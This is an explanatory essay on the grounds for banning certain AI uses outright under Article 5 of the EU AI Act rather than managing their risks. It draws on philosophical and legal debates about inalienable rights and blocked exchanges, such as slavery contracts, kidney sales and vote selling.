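# Grounds for banning uses of AI outright instead of managing their risks

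## Bans, risk management and the reasons for choosing between them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly permit the technology but attach duties that grow heavier as the likely harm grows, an approach called risk-based management. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications may have to test it, document how it works and make sure that a person can overrule it. A few laws also forbid certain uses, whatever precautions a company takes. The best-known list of such uses is in Article 5 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. Among other things, it bans the mass collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and software that infers the emotions of employees at work.

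A ban stops the harmless instances of a practice as well as the harmful ones, so it needs a stronger justification than a testing requirement does. European law requires this justification under the principle of proportionality. A prohibition on an economic activity must be suitable for its aim and be the least onerous measure that would achieve it, and its disadvantages must not be excessive. Anyone defending a ban therefore has to explain why placing conditions on the practice would not be enough.

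### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. Minimal-risk systems, the lowest level, are subject to no binding rules, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and image generators, are subject to transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or synthetic material.

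High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties of any lawful systems. Some are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others are high-risk because an annex to the Act lists their purpose, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who can get a loan. The provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) must run a documented risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. Most providers carry out that assessment themselves, as Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The provider does not have to eliminate all risk, but it must tell the deployer (the organisation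 that uses the system in its own activity) about any risk that remains.

General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have a separate chapter of rules that depend on what the models can do. Article 5 prohibits practices at the fourth level, "unacceptable risk". A company whose high-risk system fails its assessment can repair the system and try again, but no repair can make a prohibited practice lawful. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes the article as an irrebuttable presumption, meaning that the legislature has decided in advance that these practices, as it defines them, have no use compatible with fundamental rights, and no company may try to prove otherwise.

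By the Commission's count there are nine prohibited practices:

1. Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions they would not otherwise have taken, where significant harm results or is likely.
2. Exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again with significant harm.
3. Social scoring: rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
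4. Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
5. Building or enlarging facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of security-camera footage.
6. Inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting people by their biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
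8. Identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside a few listed purposes.
9. Generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

An offender faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets European companies sell prohibited systems abroad, provided nobody uses the systems' output in the Union. The European Parliament tried to ban such exports during the negotiations but failed.

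The bans also took effect well before the other rules. The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ninth, which the legislature added in 2026, since 2 December 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses named in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were both late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

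The delay suggests a practical advantage of bans. Risk management cannot begin until there are standards to meet and authorities to check compliance, whereas a ban mostly needs a definition. This advantage is easy to overstate, because definitions also take work. The Commission had to publish guidelines, with examples, to explain what the first eight bans cover.

### Categorical bans, conditional bans and exceptions

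A categorical ban forbids a defined practice regardless of the harms and benefits in a particular case. The legislature may well have weighed harms and benefits when it adopted the ban, but a police force or company is not exempt even if it shows that its own project would do more good than harm.

A conditional ban, or moratorium, forbids a practice until a stated condition is met, such as an independent body showing that the technology is safe. The ban then ends for everyone. Such a ban is based on what is currently known, and its supporters may not object to the practice itself.

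A ban with exceptions has no end date but exempts certain cases from the start. If the exception is narrow and factual, the ban is still close to a categorical one, because an official only has to check whether a case fits the description. But the official has to weigh each case if the exception covers whatever is "strictly necessary" for some purpose.

García Majado divides the prohibitions in Article 5 into absolute ones, which apply to a type of system as such, and relative ones, which apply only if the system has a certain aim or effect. The ban on scraping faces is an example of an absolute prohibition. The ban on manipulation is relative, because it applies only if the technique distorts behaviour, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm results or is likely to. If an authority cannot prove all three, the practice remains lawful. Part of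 the ninth ban works like a safety rule, since the supplier of a general image tool can avoid the ban by installing adequate safeguards. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs amending, although only the ordinary legislative process can change it. García Majado notes that technical progress could lead to the removal of a ban as well as to new ones.

"Prohibited practice" in the AI Act is therefore a legal label, and not every practice that bears it is under a categorical ban.

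### Five grounds for a ban

Philosophers, judges and economists have offered many reasons for forbidding a practice outright. Most of them come down to five grounds.

- Some rights are inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up, sell them or waive them even willingly.
- Some transactions are what the political philosopher Michael Walzer called blocked exchanges: a society forbids them because money, or another good, should not command the thing obtained.
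- Human dignity may act as a constraint on what anyone does to a person, even when that person agrees.
- Lawmakers may distrust case-by-case judgement, because whoever decided on each request would make too many mistakes.
- A loss may be irreversible, so that nobody could correct a wrong decision afterwards.

The most modest ground on the list is that nobody can tell good instances of a practice from bad ones reliably enough when judging case by case. A person who relies on it can concede that some instances are good, that the people affected would consent, and that the damage is of an ordinary kind. This argument needs no theory of rights or dignity, so it is the natural place to begin.

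### When a ban does better than case-by-case review

Legal theorists discuss this problem in terms of rules and standards. In *Rules versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when the content of the law is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast drivers may go, and a court only has to establish how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because the court also has to decide, after the event, whether the speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write because someone has to investigate the matter in advance. Standards are harder to follow and apply because drivers have to guess what a court will think, and every court has to consider the question again. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the initial work when the same situation comes up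 often, and that standards suit rare or varied conduct.

Rules and standards also differ in the mistakes they produce. A rule gives the wrong result in cases its author did not foresee or chose to ignore, such as the empty motorway at dawn. A standard avoids these mistakes if the person applying it has good judgement, but adds new ones if not. The choice between a ban and a system of permits therefore depends partly on which set of mistakes is worse.

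Suppose that 1,000 organisations ask to use a certain AI system, and that 50 of the requests are legitimate while the other 950 would lead to harmful uses. A reviewer who judges 90% of each kind correctly will approve 45 legitimate uses and 95 harmful ones. If each legitimate use does an amount of good G and each harmful use does an amount of harm H, the net benefit of review is 45G − 95H. The net benefit of a ban that everyone obeys is zero. The ban is therefore better than review, even though the reviewer is 90% accurate, whenever one harmful use does more than about 0.47 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good.

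Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 requests are legitimate and keep the reviewer the same. Review approves 450 good uses and 50 bad ones, and the threshold rises to 9. A ban makes sense only if a single bad use outweighs nine good ones. In general, if p is the share of legitimate requests and a is the reviewer's accuracy, the ban is better when

H/G > [p / (1 − p)] × [a / (1 − a)].

The first factor is the odds that a request is legitimate, and the second is the odds that the reviewer judges it correctly. The case for a ban therefore weakens when reviewers are more accurate or a larger share of requests is legitimate. If only 50 requests are legitimate but the reviewer is right 98% of the time, review approves 49 good uses and 19 bad ones, and the threshold rises from 0.47 to about 2.6.

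Changing the assumptions can favour either a ban or risk management. If the worst users ignore the law, a ban gives up the legitimate uses and prevents little harm. If legitimate users have another method that works almost as well, G is small, because it should count only what they lose by switching. Review costs money, which favours the ban. It also encourages people to disguise harmful requests as legitimate ones, so reviewers are likely to be least accurate where mistakes do the most damage. The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people, since the organisation with the permit benefits while others often bear the harm.

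The case for a ban on this ground depends on evidence about how common legitimate uses are and how well anyone can recognise them, so it can expire if that evidence changes. The form of the ban also matters, because a legislature that distrusts case-by-case judgement gains little from a ban that authorities can apply only by judging each case. García Majado observes that the relative prohibitions in Article 5 leave wide discretion to the bodies that apply them, which have to judge intentions and probabilities.

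### Do bans belong in risk regulation?

The dispute over whether some uses of AI should be ruled out without negotiation predates the AI Act. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines, which were originally meant to include "red lines". On 19 March 2019, shortly before publication, one of the members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, showed slides at the European Parliament stating that no non-negotiable red lines were left. Metzinger (2019) added that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* confirms that the wording changed and that the final text refers to "concerns" and "tensions" that companies should weigh and document. According to the same article, 23 of the 52 experts were company employees, industry had 26 representatives when lobby associations were included, and four members were specialists in ethics.

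These numbers show that industry had enough influence to remove the red lines, but they do not prove that it did so. Metzinger was also involved in the dispute himself. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, an excerpt from an article of his, he calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. The group's policy recommendations of June 2019 favoured risk-based governance, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

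The Commission's 2021 draft law brought back prohibitions, covering manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and some real-time biometric identification by the police. The Parliament then obtained further bans on scraping faces, inferring emotions at work and in schools, biometric categorisation and predicting individual crimes.

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that a law which claims to be based on risk should weigh risks against benefits, base its categories on evidence and classify systems case by case. In his view, the AI Act does none of these properly. It lists practices with unacceptable risk but gives no criteria for what makes a risk unacceptable. The Commission admitted in 2021 that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and the Parliament and the Council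 proposed further bans with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are the product of a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". He prefers the EU's law on medical devices, under which a manufacturer may accept a risk if it can show that the benefits outweigh it. Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the research, and describes the views as independent.

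The complaint about missing criteria is strong. Even someone who thinks that some practices violate dignity should be able to say which ones and why. The complaint about missing benefits is weaker, because it assumes that benefits can justify the practice, which those who defend a ban on grounds of dignity deny. If a practice is wrong in the way that buying a vote is wrong, evidence that it is useful does not count in its favour. Ebers's demand for evidence is right, however, when a ban rests on distrust of case-by-case judgement, because that argument depends on error rates.

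Although it fits awkwardly with his main thesis, Ebers also concedes that a risk-based approach is hard to reconcile with fundamental rights. His reasons are that an activity either violates a right or does not, and that people analysing risk across a whole society can overlook an immense harm to one person.

Orwat and colleagues start from this concession. They argue that in environmental or workplace safety, science can find the dose at which a chemical begins to do harm, and a regulator can set a limit below it, but rights have no such threshold. Research can identify what causes an algorithm to discriminate, but it cannot determine how much discrimination is acceptable. The numbers that engineers use instead involve hidden moral choices. For instance, the many statistical measures of fairness rest on different ideas of justice, so choosing a measure means choosing among those ideas. A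 score can also distract from the option of not using AI at all. In their view, accepting that some percentage of the population will suffer rights violations treats those people as having less than equal worth, and dignity in particular should not be weighed against other interests. They regard the bans in Article 5 as a partial answer, and see the same problem in some systems that the Act permits as high-risk, such as certain tools that estimate whether an offender will reoffend.

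This is a good argument against the idea that data alone can determine the acceptable level of risk. It is a weaker argument for bans, because every institution that handles rights makes errors. Criminal courts staffed entirely by humans do, and few people conclude that trials treat defendants as having unequal worth. Citizens can demand a fair procedure and a remedy, which conditions on a system's use can sometimes provide. Orwat and colleagues also accept that most rights other than dignity can give way to other interests, under strict tests of necessity and proportionality. So showing that a system endangers a right does not settle whether to ban it. In their view, it does mean that a legislature or a court should decide, rather than the company that sells the system or a technical standards committee.

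International law has not yet settled the choice between bans and risk management. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI. Article 16, on risk management, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures where uses of AI may be incompatible with human rights. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) also describes this duty. Parties only have to make the assessment, so a government that considers every possible ban and rejects them all has complied. This limited obligation probably helped to attract signatures. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and eight other states signed on 5 September 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

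### Three questions to put to a ban

Much of this dispute concerns bans in general, but the grounds for bans differ so much that one ban may be justified while another on the same list is not. Three questions help identify the actual ground for a particular ban.

One way to choose between a ban and risk management is to ask whether the objection would remain if the system never made a mistake and worked equally well for everyone. An objection that would disappear is performance-based, and it supports testing, or at most a moratorium until the system improves. An objection that would remain is principle-based. Official reasons often mix the two. The preamble to the AI Act criticises emotion recognition as unreliable and also as intrusive where one side holds power over the other. Better engineering might fix the unreliability but make the intrusion worse. Objections based on distrust of case-by-case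 judgement would also remain, because a flawless system is still dangerous in the wrong hands, but they would disappear if reviewers never made mistakes.

One test of an objection to a use of AI is whether it would remain if everyone affected freely consented. Consent would remove much of the objection to collecting people's photographs, but not an objection based on inalienable rights or dignity. Those grounds are controversial because they may justify overriding the choice of the person they protect. The test works only if the consent is real. If an employee agrees to monitoring to avoid dismissal, that agreement doesn't show that the objection fails.

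A law's exceptions can cast doubt on its stated reason for a ban. García Majado points out that if emotion recognition is unreliable in an office, it is also unreliable at a border crossing, where the imbalance of power is greater, yet the ban covers only workplaces and schools. The freedom to export banned systems raises the same doubt, because a practice that offends human dignity at home also offends it abroad. The stated reason may not be the real one, or it may be sound and the legislature may have accepted a narrower ban as a compromise. In the second case, the ban should be wider.

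## What may not be sold or signed away: slavery contracts, kidneys and votes

Courts normally enforce agreements between competent adults, but they refuse to enforce a few kinds even when both sides understand the deal and want it. No court in a modern democracy will enforce a contract in which a person agrees to be a slave. A healthy person may donate a kidney to a stranger, but selling one is illegal in almost every country. Citizens may not sell their votes, and in most elections they may not give them away either.

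Bans on slavery contracts, kidney sales and vote selling apply even when everyone directly involved genuinely consents. A defender of the bans therefore needs a reason that holds despite that consent, and philosophers and lawyers have found several by arguing about these cases.

### Slavery contracts

Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century textbook of Roman law, provided for voluntary slavery, in which free people sold themselves. Ellerman argues in *Inalienable Rights* that the best past defences of slavery and autocracy appealed to consent, so objecting only to coercion does not answer them.

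John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, though the book otherwise opposes protecting adults from themselves. Mill thought people should be left alone because a person's voluntary choice of a way of life is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable, and because people usually do best when they pursue their own good in their own way. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices. Because he cannot leave, his staying is no evidence that he wants to be a slave. The sale therefore defeats the purpose of respecting his choices, and Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free".

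Taken literally, this conclusion covers too much, because people who enlist in an army for ten years or have an irreversible operation also give up future choices, and few of us want courts to stop them. Mill saw this difficulty. He thought his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but also that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom.

Mill's remarks on withdrawal are more helpful. He held that people who have bound themselves to each other should be able to release one another if nobody else is affected. He also doubted that any contract, except those about money or money's worth, should leave no way out. The Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom he cites, wanted contracts for personal services to bind people only for a limited time. Mill added that someone who withdraws may still owe something to those who planned their lives around the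 promise, and to any children. On this reading, the objection is to a contract that can never end, and a man may obey another person all his life as long as he remains free to stop.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, later set out more exactly what people do when they give up a right. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, separates several acts that are easy to confuse:

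- People forfeit a right when they lose it through their own wrongdoing. A murderous attacker, for example, forfeits the right not to be killed by the victim in self-defence.
- People waive a right when they choose not to insist on it. A homeowner who lets a guest in waives the right to keep that guest out, and can ask the guest to leave later.
- People relinquish a right when they give up the right itself and can no longer fall back on it. If they pass it to someone else, as in a sale of land, they transfer it.

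For Feinberg, an inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give up or transfer. The holder may still be able to forfeit it, as John Locke thought people could forfeit the right to life. The right also doesn't have to be absolute, because an emergency can justify overriding a right that its holder still has. Feinberg describes a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong but owes the owner compensation, which makes sense only if the owner had a right all along.

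Feinberg also distinguishes discretionary rights from mandatory ones, to show that an inalienable right to life is compatible with a right to die. A discretionary right includes the freedom not to use it, as the right to travel includes the right to stay at home. A mandatory right can be exercised in only one way. Children's right to schooling is mandatory, for example, because they have to attend. Feinberg finds such rights reasonable for children but demeaning for adults. If the right to life were mandatory, a dying patient would have a duty to go on living. If it is discretionary but inalienable, the patient can ask to die and can also change her mind, because she never loses the right.

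*Inalienable Rights* (McConnell, 2000) gives a stricter account. Most rights restrain other people, but an inalienable right also seems to restrain its holder, because others may not encroach on it even with the holder's consent. In medicine, McConnell treats informed consent as one such right. On this view, a surgeon could not rely on a form in which a patient agreed never to be told anything.

These accounts support different laws. If people may waive a right but not relinquish it, the law must let them change their minds but can otherwise leave them alone. If consent does not count at all, the law may have to forbid the act itself.

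Robert Nozick, the leading libertarian philosopher of the 1970s, rejected both restrictions. He wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. This view rests on self-ownership. If people own themselves as fully as they own their houses, they can sell themselves too, and anyone who stops them is claiming a share in someone else's property. Less radical views of freedom can support the same conclusion. Feinberg held in his later work that each person alone should decide what to do with their own life where nobody else's interests are directly involved. Richard Arneson observes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that this sovereignty includes the power to transfer almost all of one's rights over oneself.

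Ellerman objects in another essay, *Inalienable Rights: Part I*, that Nozick had no concept of a right that its holder keeps even after agreeing to give it up. That is true, but a libertarian could reply that Nozick didn't need one. A better objection is that ownership does not always include the power to sell. An airline passenger, for example, has an exclusive right to a seat but usually cannot transfer the ticket. So "nobody else owns me" does not by itself imply "I can sell myself".

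Enforcement is the harder problem for Nozick. A slavery contract makes no practical difference until the slave wants to leave. The buyer must then ask a court to send officers after the slave, whose refusal is as genuine as the earlier consent was. It is not obvious why a decision made at twenty should override every decision the same person makes later.

Still, people who cannot give up a right cannot assure others that they won't use it. In medical research, for example, the consensus is that volunteers may leave a study whenever they like and cannot sign this right away. Chwang argues in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* that they should sometimes be able to. He thinks we should presume that people can give up their rights, because allowing it is not illegitimately coercive and the usual paternalistic reasons for preventing it are weak. His argument is plausible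 for a harmless six-week study that is useless unless everyone finishes. It becomes less plausible as the commitment gets longer and the person's future wishes get harder to predict, and a slavery contract is the extreme case of both.

### Kidneys

The law lets people donate a kidney even though they cannot get it back, so Mill's worry about being unable to withdraw does not explain the ban on selling one. Lawyers and economists have instead asked what difference payment makes.

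Much of their vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). When people's interests conflict, the state decides which side to favour, and the favoured side has an entitlement. The state must also choose how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without permission but must pay a price set by a court or another public body. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it.

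Liability rules exist because bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal. Suppose that 1,000 people each own a plot of land that is worth $8,000 to them, and that the 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each for a park on the site. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, but the sale may collapse because each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference. Compulsory purchase is a liability rule that lets the town avoid this problem. A liability rule for kidneys would let a hospital remove one from an unwilling person and pay compensation. Existing law protects people much more strongly against having a kidney taken, but it also stops them from selling one.

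The loss from that restriction is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a healthy man would sell a kidney for $10,000 and a patient would pay up to $50,000 for it. At a price of $30,000, each is $20,000 better off by his own estimate, and any other price between the two limits divides the same $40,000 differently. A ban prevents this joint gain, so anyone who defends it needs a reason from outside the bargain, or a reason to think that one of the parties has misjudged it. The loss may also be more serious than the dollar figure, because a patient's offer depends on wealth as well as on the wish to live. About 100,000 people were on the American waiting list for a kidney in 2015, and most of them would never get one, according to *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (2015), a Cato Unbound essay by the political philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski.

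The simplest reason Calabresi and Melamed consider for banning a sale is harm to third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to negotiate. The state could tax such sales by the amount of the damage. But if the damage clearly exceeds anything a polluter would pay, a ban achieves the same result without the effort of working out the tax. Kidney sales do not obviously harm third parties in this way.

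However, they may have offended onlookers. Calabresi and Melamed use "moralisms" for the distress that some people feel because others sell their organs or their freedom. No court can put an acceptable figure on this distress, so the state has to ignore it or forbid the sale. But if we could measure it, and a million people would each pay five cents to prevent the sale in the example, their $50,000 would outweigh the $40,000 that the buyer and seller would gain. The patient would then lose the transplant to spare a million strangers slight discomfort. By the same reasoning, repugnance alone could justify a ban on almost anything unpopular, and it would have supported laws against interracial marriage wherever enough people disliked it.

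Paternalism comes in two forms. In what Calabresi and Melamed call self-paternalism, people support a restriction on themselves because they expect to be tempted later, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. True paternalism is the judgement that someone else knows better than the seller what will make the seller better off. Either form could justify a waiting period and independent medical advice for kidney sellers. To justify a ban, a paternalist would also have to show that bad decisions are so common, and so hard to detect, that screening would not be enough.

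A ban on selling something also shifts wealth from one group to another. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a ban on selling babies, which makes poor people who could have sold one poorer and couples who obtain a child free of charge richer. They warn that supporters of a ban may want to benefit one group while defending the ban on other grounds. Where kidney sales are banned, the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital are still paid for a transplant, and only the donor is expected to act out of generosity.

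Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and economics, pointed out in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) that the law has options between a free market and a complete ban. It can limit who may hold something, what they may do with it and how they may pass it on. Allowing or banning sales and gifts separately already gives four combinations.

| | Gift allowed | Gift forbidden |
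|---|---|---|
| **Sale allowed** | Ordinary property, such as a bicycle | The assets of an insolvent debtor, who may sell them at a fair price but not give them away to keep them from creditors |
| **Sale forbidden** | A kidney from a living donor | A vote |

Partial restrictions on kidney sales can address some of the objections while keeping some of the benefits. For example, a law could make a public agency the only permitted buyer and require it to distribute kidneys by medical need, so that rich patients could not outbid poor ones. This would not address the objection that paying for a kidney is wrong whoever pays.

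In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Radin (1987) tried to explain why someone might think that some things should not be sold. She calls things market-inalienable if people may give them away but not sell them. She distinguishes fungible property, which can be replaced with money or a similar item without loss to its owner, from personal property, which has become bound up with who its owner is. Strong attachment is not enough to make a thing personal. Radin accepts people's attachment to their homes but not a robber baron's attachment to his empire, so which attachments count depends on a judgement about what makes a human life go well.

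Radin thinks bodily integrity is too personal even to be personal property. She criticises economists who analyse rape as a kind of theft in a market for sex and marriage. They agree that it should be a crime, but weighing the victim's harm against the rapist's benefit means counting rape as a benefit to him. Ebers's demand that a law weigh risks against benefits fails for gains of this kind. A patient's gain from a kidney is different because nobody thinks it wrong to want to live, so Radin's example doesn't settle whether organs may be sold.

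Two of her arguments for market-inalienability do bear on it. The prophylactic argument is that people usually sell something so personal out of desperation, and that a general ban protects them more reliably than an inquiry into each seller's motives. The domino theory is that allowing sales makes gifts mean less. A woman who donates a kidney where kidneys can't be sold gives someone a chance to live. If kidneys sell for $30,000, her donation begins to look like a gift of $30,000, and fewer people may want to make it.

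Radin does not think this effect is inevitable, since people still love houses that have a market price. The evidence is also ambiguous. When day-care centres in Haifa began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The political philosopher Michael Sandel takes this as evidence that a price can replace a sense of obligation. An essay in Cato Unbound suggests instead that the low fine led parents to conclude that lateness was only a minor nuisance. The result fits both explanations. Brennan and Jaworski also cite research in which people from market societies were more trusting and generous than others, but a comparison of whole societies is weak evidence of what would happen to organ donation.

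The most difficult problem is one Radin raises against her own position, which she calls the double bind. If poor people sell their kidneys because they are desperate, the sale may injure them as persons. But a ban leaves them just as desperate and takes away the option they thought best. The man in the example loses $20,000 by his own reckoning, for the sake of an ideal that is easier for comfortable people to uphold. Radin's main answer is that a society that bans such sales in the name of the poor should also redistribute wealth and power. Until it does, each case needs a separate judgement, and the best available rule may be what she calls incomplete commodification. For instance, she would decriminalise prostitution but forbid pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. She would ban baby-selling completely, because the child has no say and because children would learn to think of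 their sex, looks and predicted intelligence in terms of money if babies had a price.

The double bind weakens any ban that rests on the seller's poverty. Satz (2023) adds in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* that bans can drive such trades underground without removing their causes, and notes the thriving black market in kidneys. A person who sells a kidney illegally has neither a contract nor reliable medical care.

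### Votes and exemptions from the draft

Some bans have little to do with protecting the seller. Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) examines what happens when money obtained in one part of life buys advantages in all the others. Walzer argues that societies distribute many goods, including money, political office, medical care, education and honour, and that each has its own standard for who should get it, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Prizes should go to those who deserve them, for example, and medical care to those who are ill. He calls a good dominant when people can use it to get many other goods regardless of those standards. His principle is that having one good should not by itself entitle anyone to another.

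This leads to an unusual view of equality. Walzer does not mind much if some people have more money than others, so long as it only buys yachts and fine food. He minds when it buys verdicts. To keep money in its place, societies block certain exchanges, and Walzer lists fourteen kinds:

1. human beings;
2. political power and influence, including votes;
3. criminal justice;
4. freedom of speech, the press, religion and assembly;
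5. rights to marry and have children;
6. the right to leave the country;
7. exemption from military service, jury duty and other work that the community imposes;
8. political office;
9. basic services such as police protection and schooling, which money may only supplement;
10. desperate exchanges, such as work for less than the minimum wage;
11. prizes and honours;
12. divine grace;
13. love and friendship;
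14. criminal goods and services, such as murder for hire.

The list mixes things nobody can buy, such as love and divine grace, with things that are all too easy to buy, such as votes and verdicts.

His example of an exemption from military service comes from the American Civil War. The draft law that Congress passed in March 1863 allowed a drafted man to avoid service by hiring a substitute or paying the government $300. The fee was meant to help the less wealthy, because substitutes could cost as much as $1,500. But $300 was still close to a year's wages for an unskilled labourer, and people complained of "a rich man's war and a poor man's fight". Congress abolished the fee for most men in 1864 but continued to allow substitutes.

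Poor men did not always end up in the army, however. *Which Poor Man's Fight?* (Anbinder, 2006) begins with Hugh Boyle, a 27-year-old labourer who was the only resident of Five Points, a New York slum, forced into the army by the draft, though few of his neighbours could afford the $300 fee. The objection that the fee sent the poor to die in place of the rich depends on who actually served, and some cities and counties helped men to pay. Walzer objects instead that the republic imposed a dangerous duty on its citizens in common and then sold exemptions, which turned a public obligation into a private transaction. This is a principle-based objection, because it would remain even if every substitute were well paid and glad to go.

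Walzer's principle forbids selling exemptions from a shared duty, but it cannot by itself establish that there should be a shared duty. This makes it hard to apply to armies that pay volunteers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, partly on the advice of the economist Milton Friedman, who compared the draft to indentured servitude. Satz notes that by 2009 there were more private military contractors than American troops in Afghanistan. No one buys an exemption now because no one has a duty to serve, yet most citizens can still leave the fighting to people who need the wages more.

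The main weakness of Walzer's theory is its reliance on shared meanings. People disagree about what medical care or education is for. In a society where everyone accepted a caste system, the shared meaning of office might be that only the highest caste should hold it. The philosopher Debra Satz rejects this part of the theory for a similar reason. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she points out that safety has no single social meaning that requires equal shares, since we let people buy safer cars than their neighbours can afford. She asks instead what a market does to the people in it, and whether they can still deal with each other as equals.

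Satz names four marks of what she calls a noxious market, two about the position of the people who trade and two about the results.

- Weak agency: people lack important information about the deal, or others trade on their behalf.
- Vulnerability: one side is so poor or needs the good so badly that it will accept almost any terms.
- Extreme harm to individuals: the market leaves someone destitute or damages another basic interest.
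- Extreme harm to society: the market undermines people's ability to live together as equals, for instance by making some of them servile.

A market may be noxious because it scores high on one mark or on several. Satz does not provide a scale, so two people can use her list and reach different verdicts. The list is useful because it connects each problem to a remedy. Better information may fix weak agency, and a higher income may fix vulnerability. She reserves outright bans mainly for markets that destroy equal standing, since neither remedy would be enough there.

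Vote-selling illustrates the difference. Suppose a company wants a town of 10,000 voters to pass a policy that would earn the company $300,000 but cost each voter $100, or $1 million in total. It needs 5,001 votes and offers $20 for each, so the votes would cost it about $100,000. Each voter knows that one vote is very unlikely to change the result, so refusing means giving up $20 and probably suffering the policy anyway. If enough voters accept, the policy passes, leaving each seller $80 worse off than if nobody had sold, and each voter who refused $100 worse off.

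By Satz's criteria, agency is weak in the market for votes, because voters who refuse to sell suffer the consequences of deals they took no part in. The sellers are also likely to be poor, and so vulnerable, because $20 matters more to poor people. The harm to each individual is real but not extreme, while the harm to society is much greater because political power goes to whoever can pay for it. Satz quotes the economist James Tobin's remark that any good graduate student could write a short proof that voluntary trade in votes benefits both buyers and sellers. Such a proof considers each trade separately and leaves out the damage that thousands of trades do together.

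Satz argues that even if all voters were well informed and equally rich, a market in votes would distort the rule of one person, one vote, and voters would be selling something they do not fully own. She also describes a more demanding, republican idea of democracy, in which voting is the last step of a common discussion about what is good for everyone, and a voter who votes for pay has left that discussion. Krawiec (2009) makes the related point that some things are so closely tied to a person's rights and duties as a member of the community that the state does not let anyone transfer them at all.

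The ban therefore protects everyone else from the sale, which makes it easier to defend than the ban on selling kidneys. The double bind has much less force here, because poor voters forgo $20 but keep a share of power they could not afford to buy back. The ban is also simple to enforce. Under a secret ballot, the buyer can't check how the seller voted, so the promise is worth very little.

### May people sell whatever they may give away?

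Brennan and Jaworski think that most of these objections are mistaken. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits*, they argue that payment never makes a permissible act wrong. They accept that nobody should sell child pornography or hire a killer, but only because nobody should have child pornography or kill people at all. They also accept incidental limits. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell a baseball bat to a man who has just announced that he will beat someone to death with it, but this doesn't show that selling bats is wrong in itself.

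To refute the view that people may buy and sell anything they may do, have or give away for free, a critic must find an exception and show that the objection to selling it holds under every possible design of the market. If the objection is that sellers are desperate, buyers could deal only with people who are not, and if it is that sellers are ignorant, they could take a course first. Many popular objections do not meet the second requirement, including most of those that rest on weak agency or vulnerability. They are reasons to regulate a market and would justify, at most, banning it until someone designed a better one.

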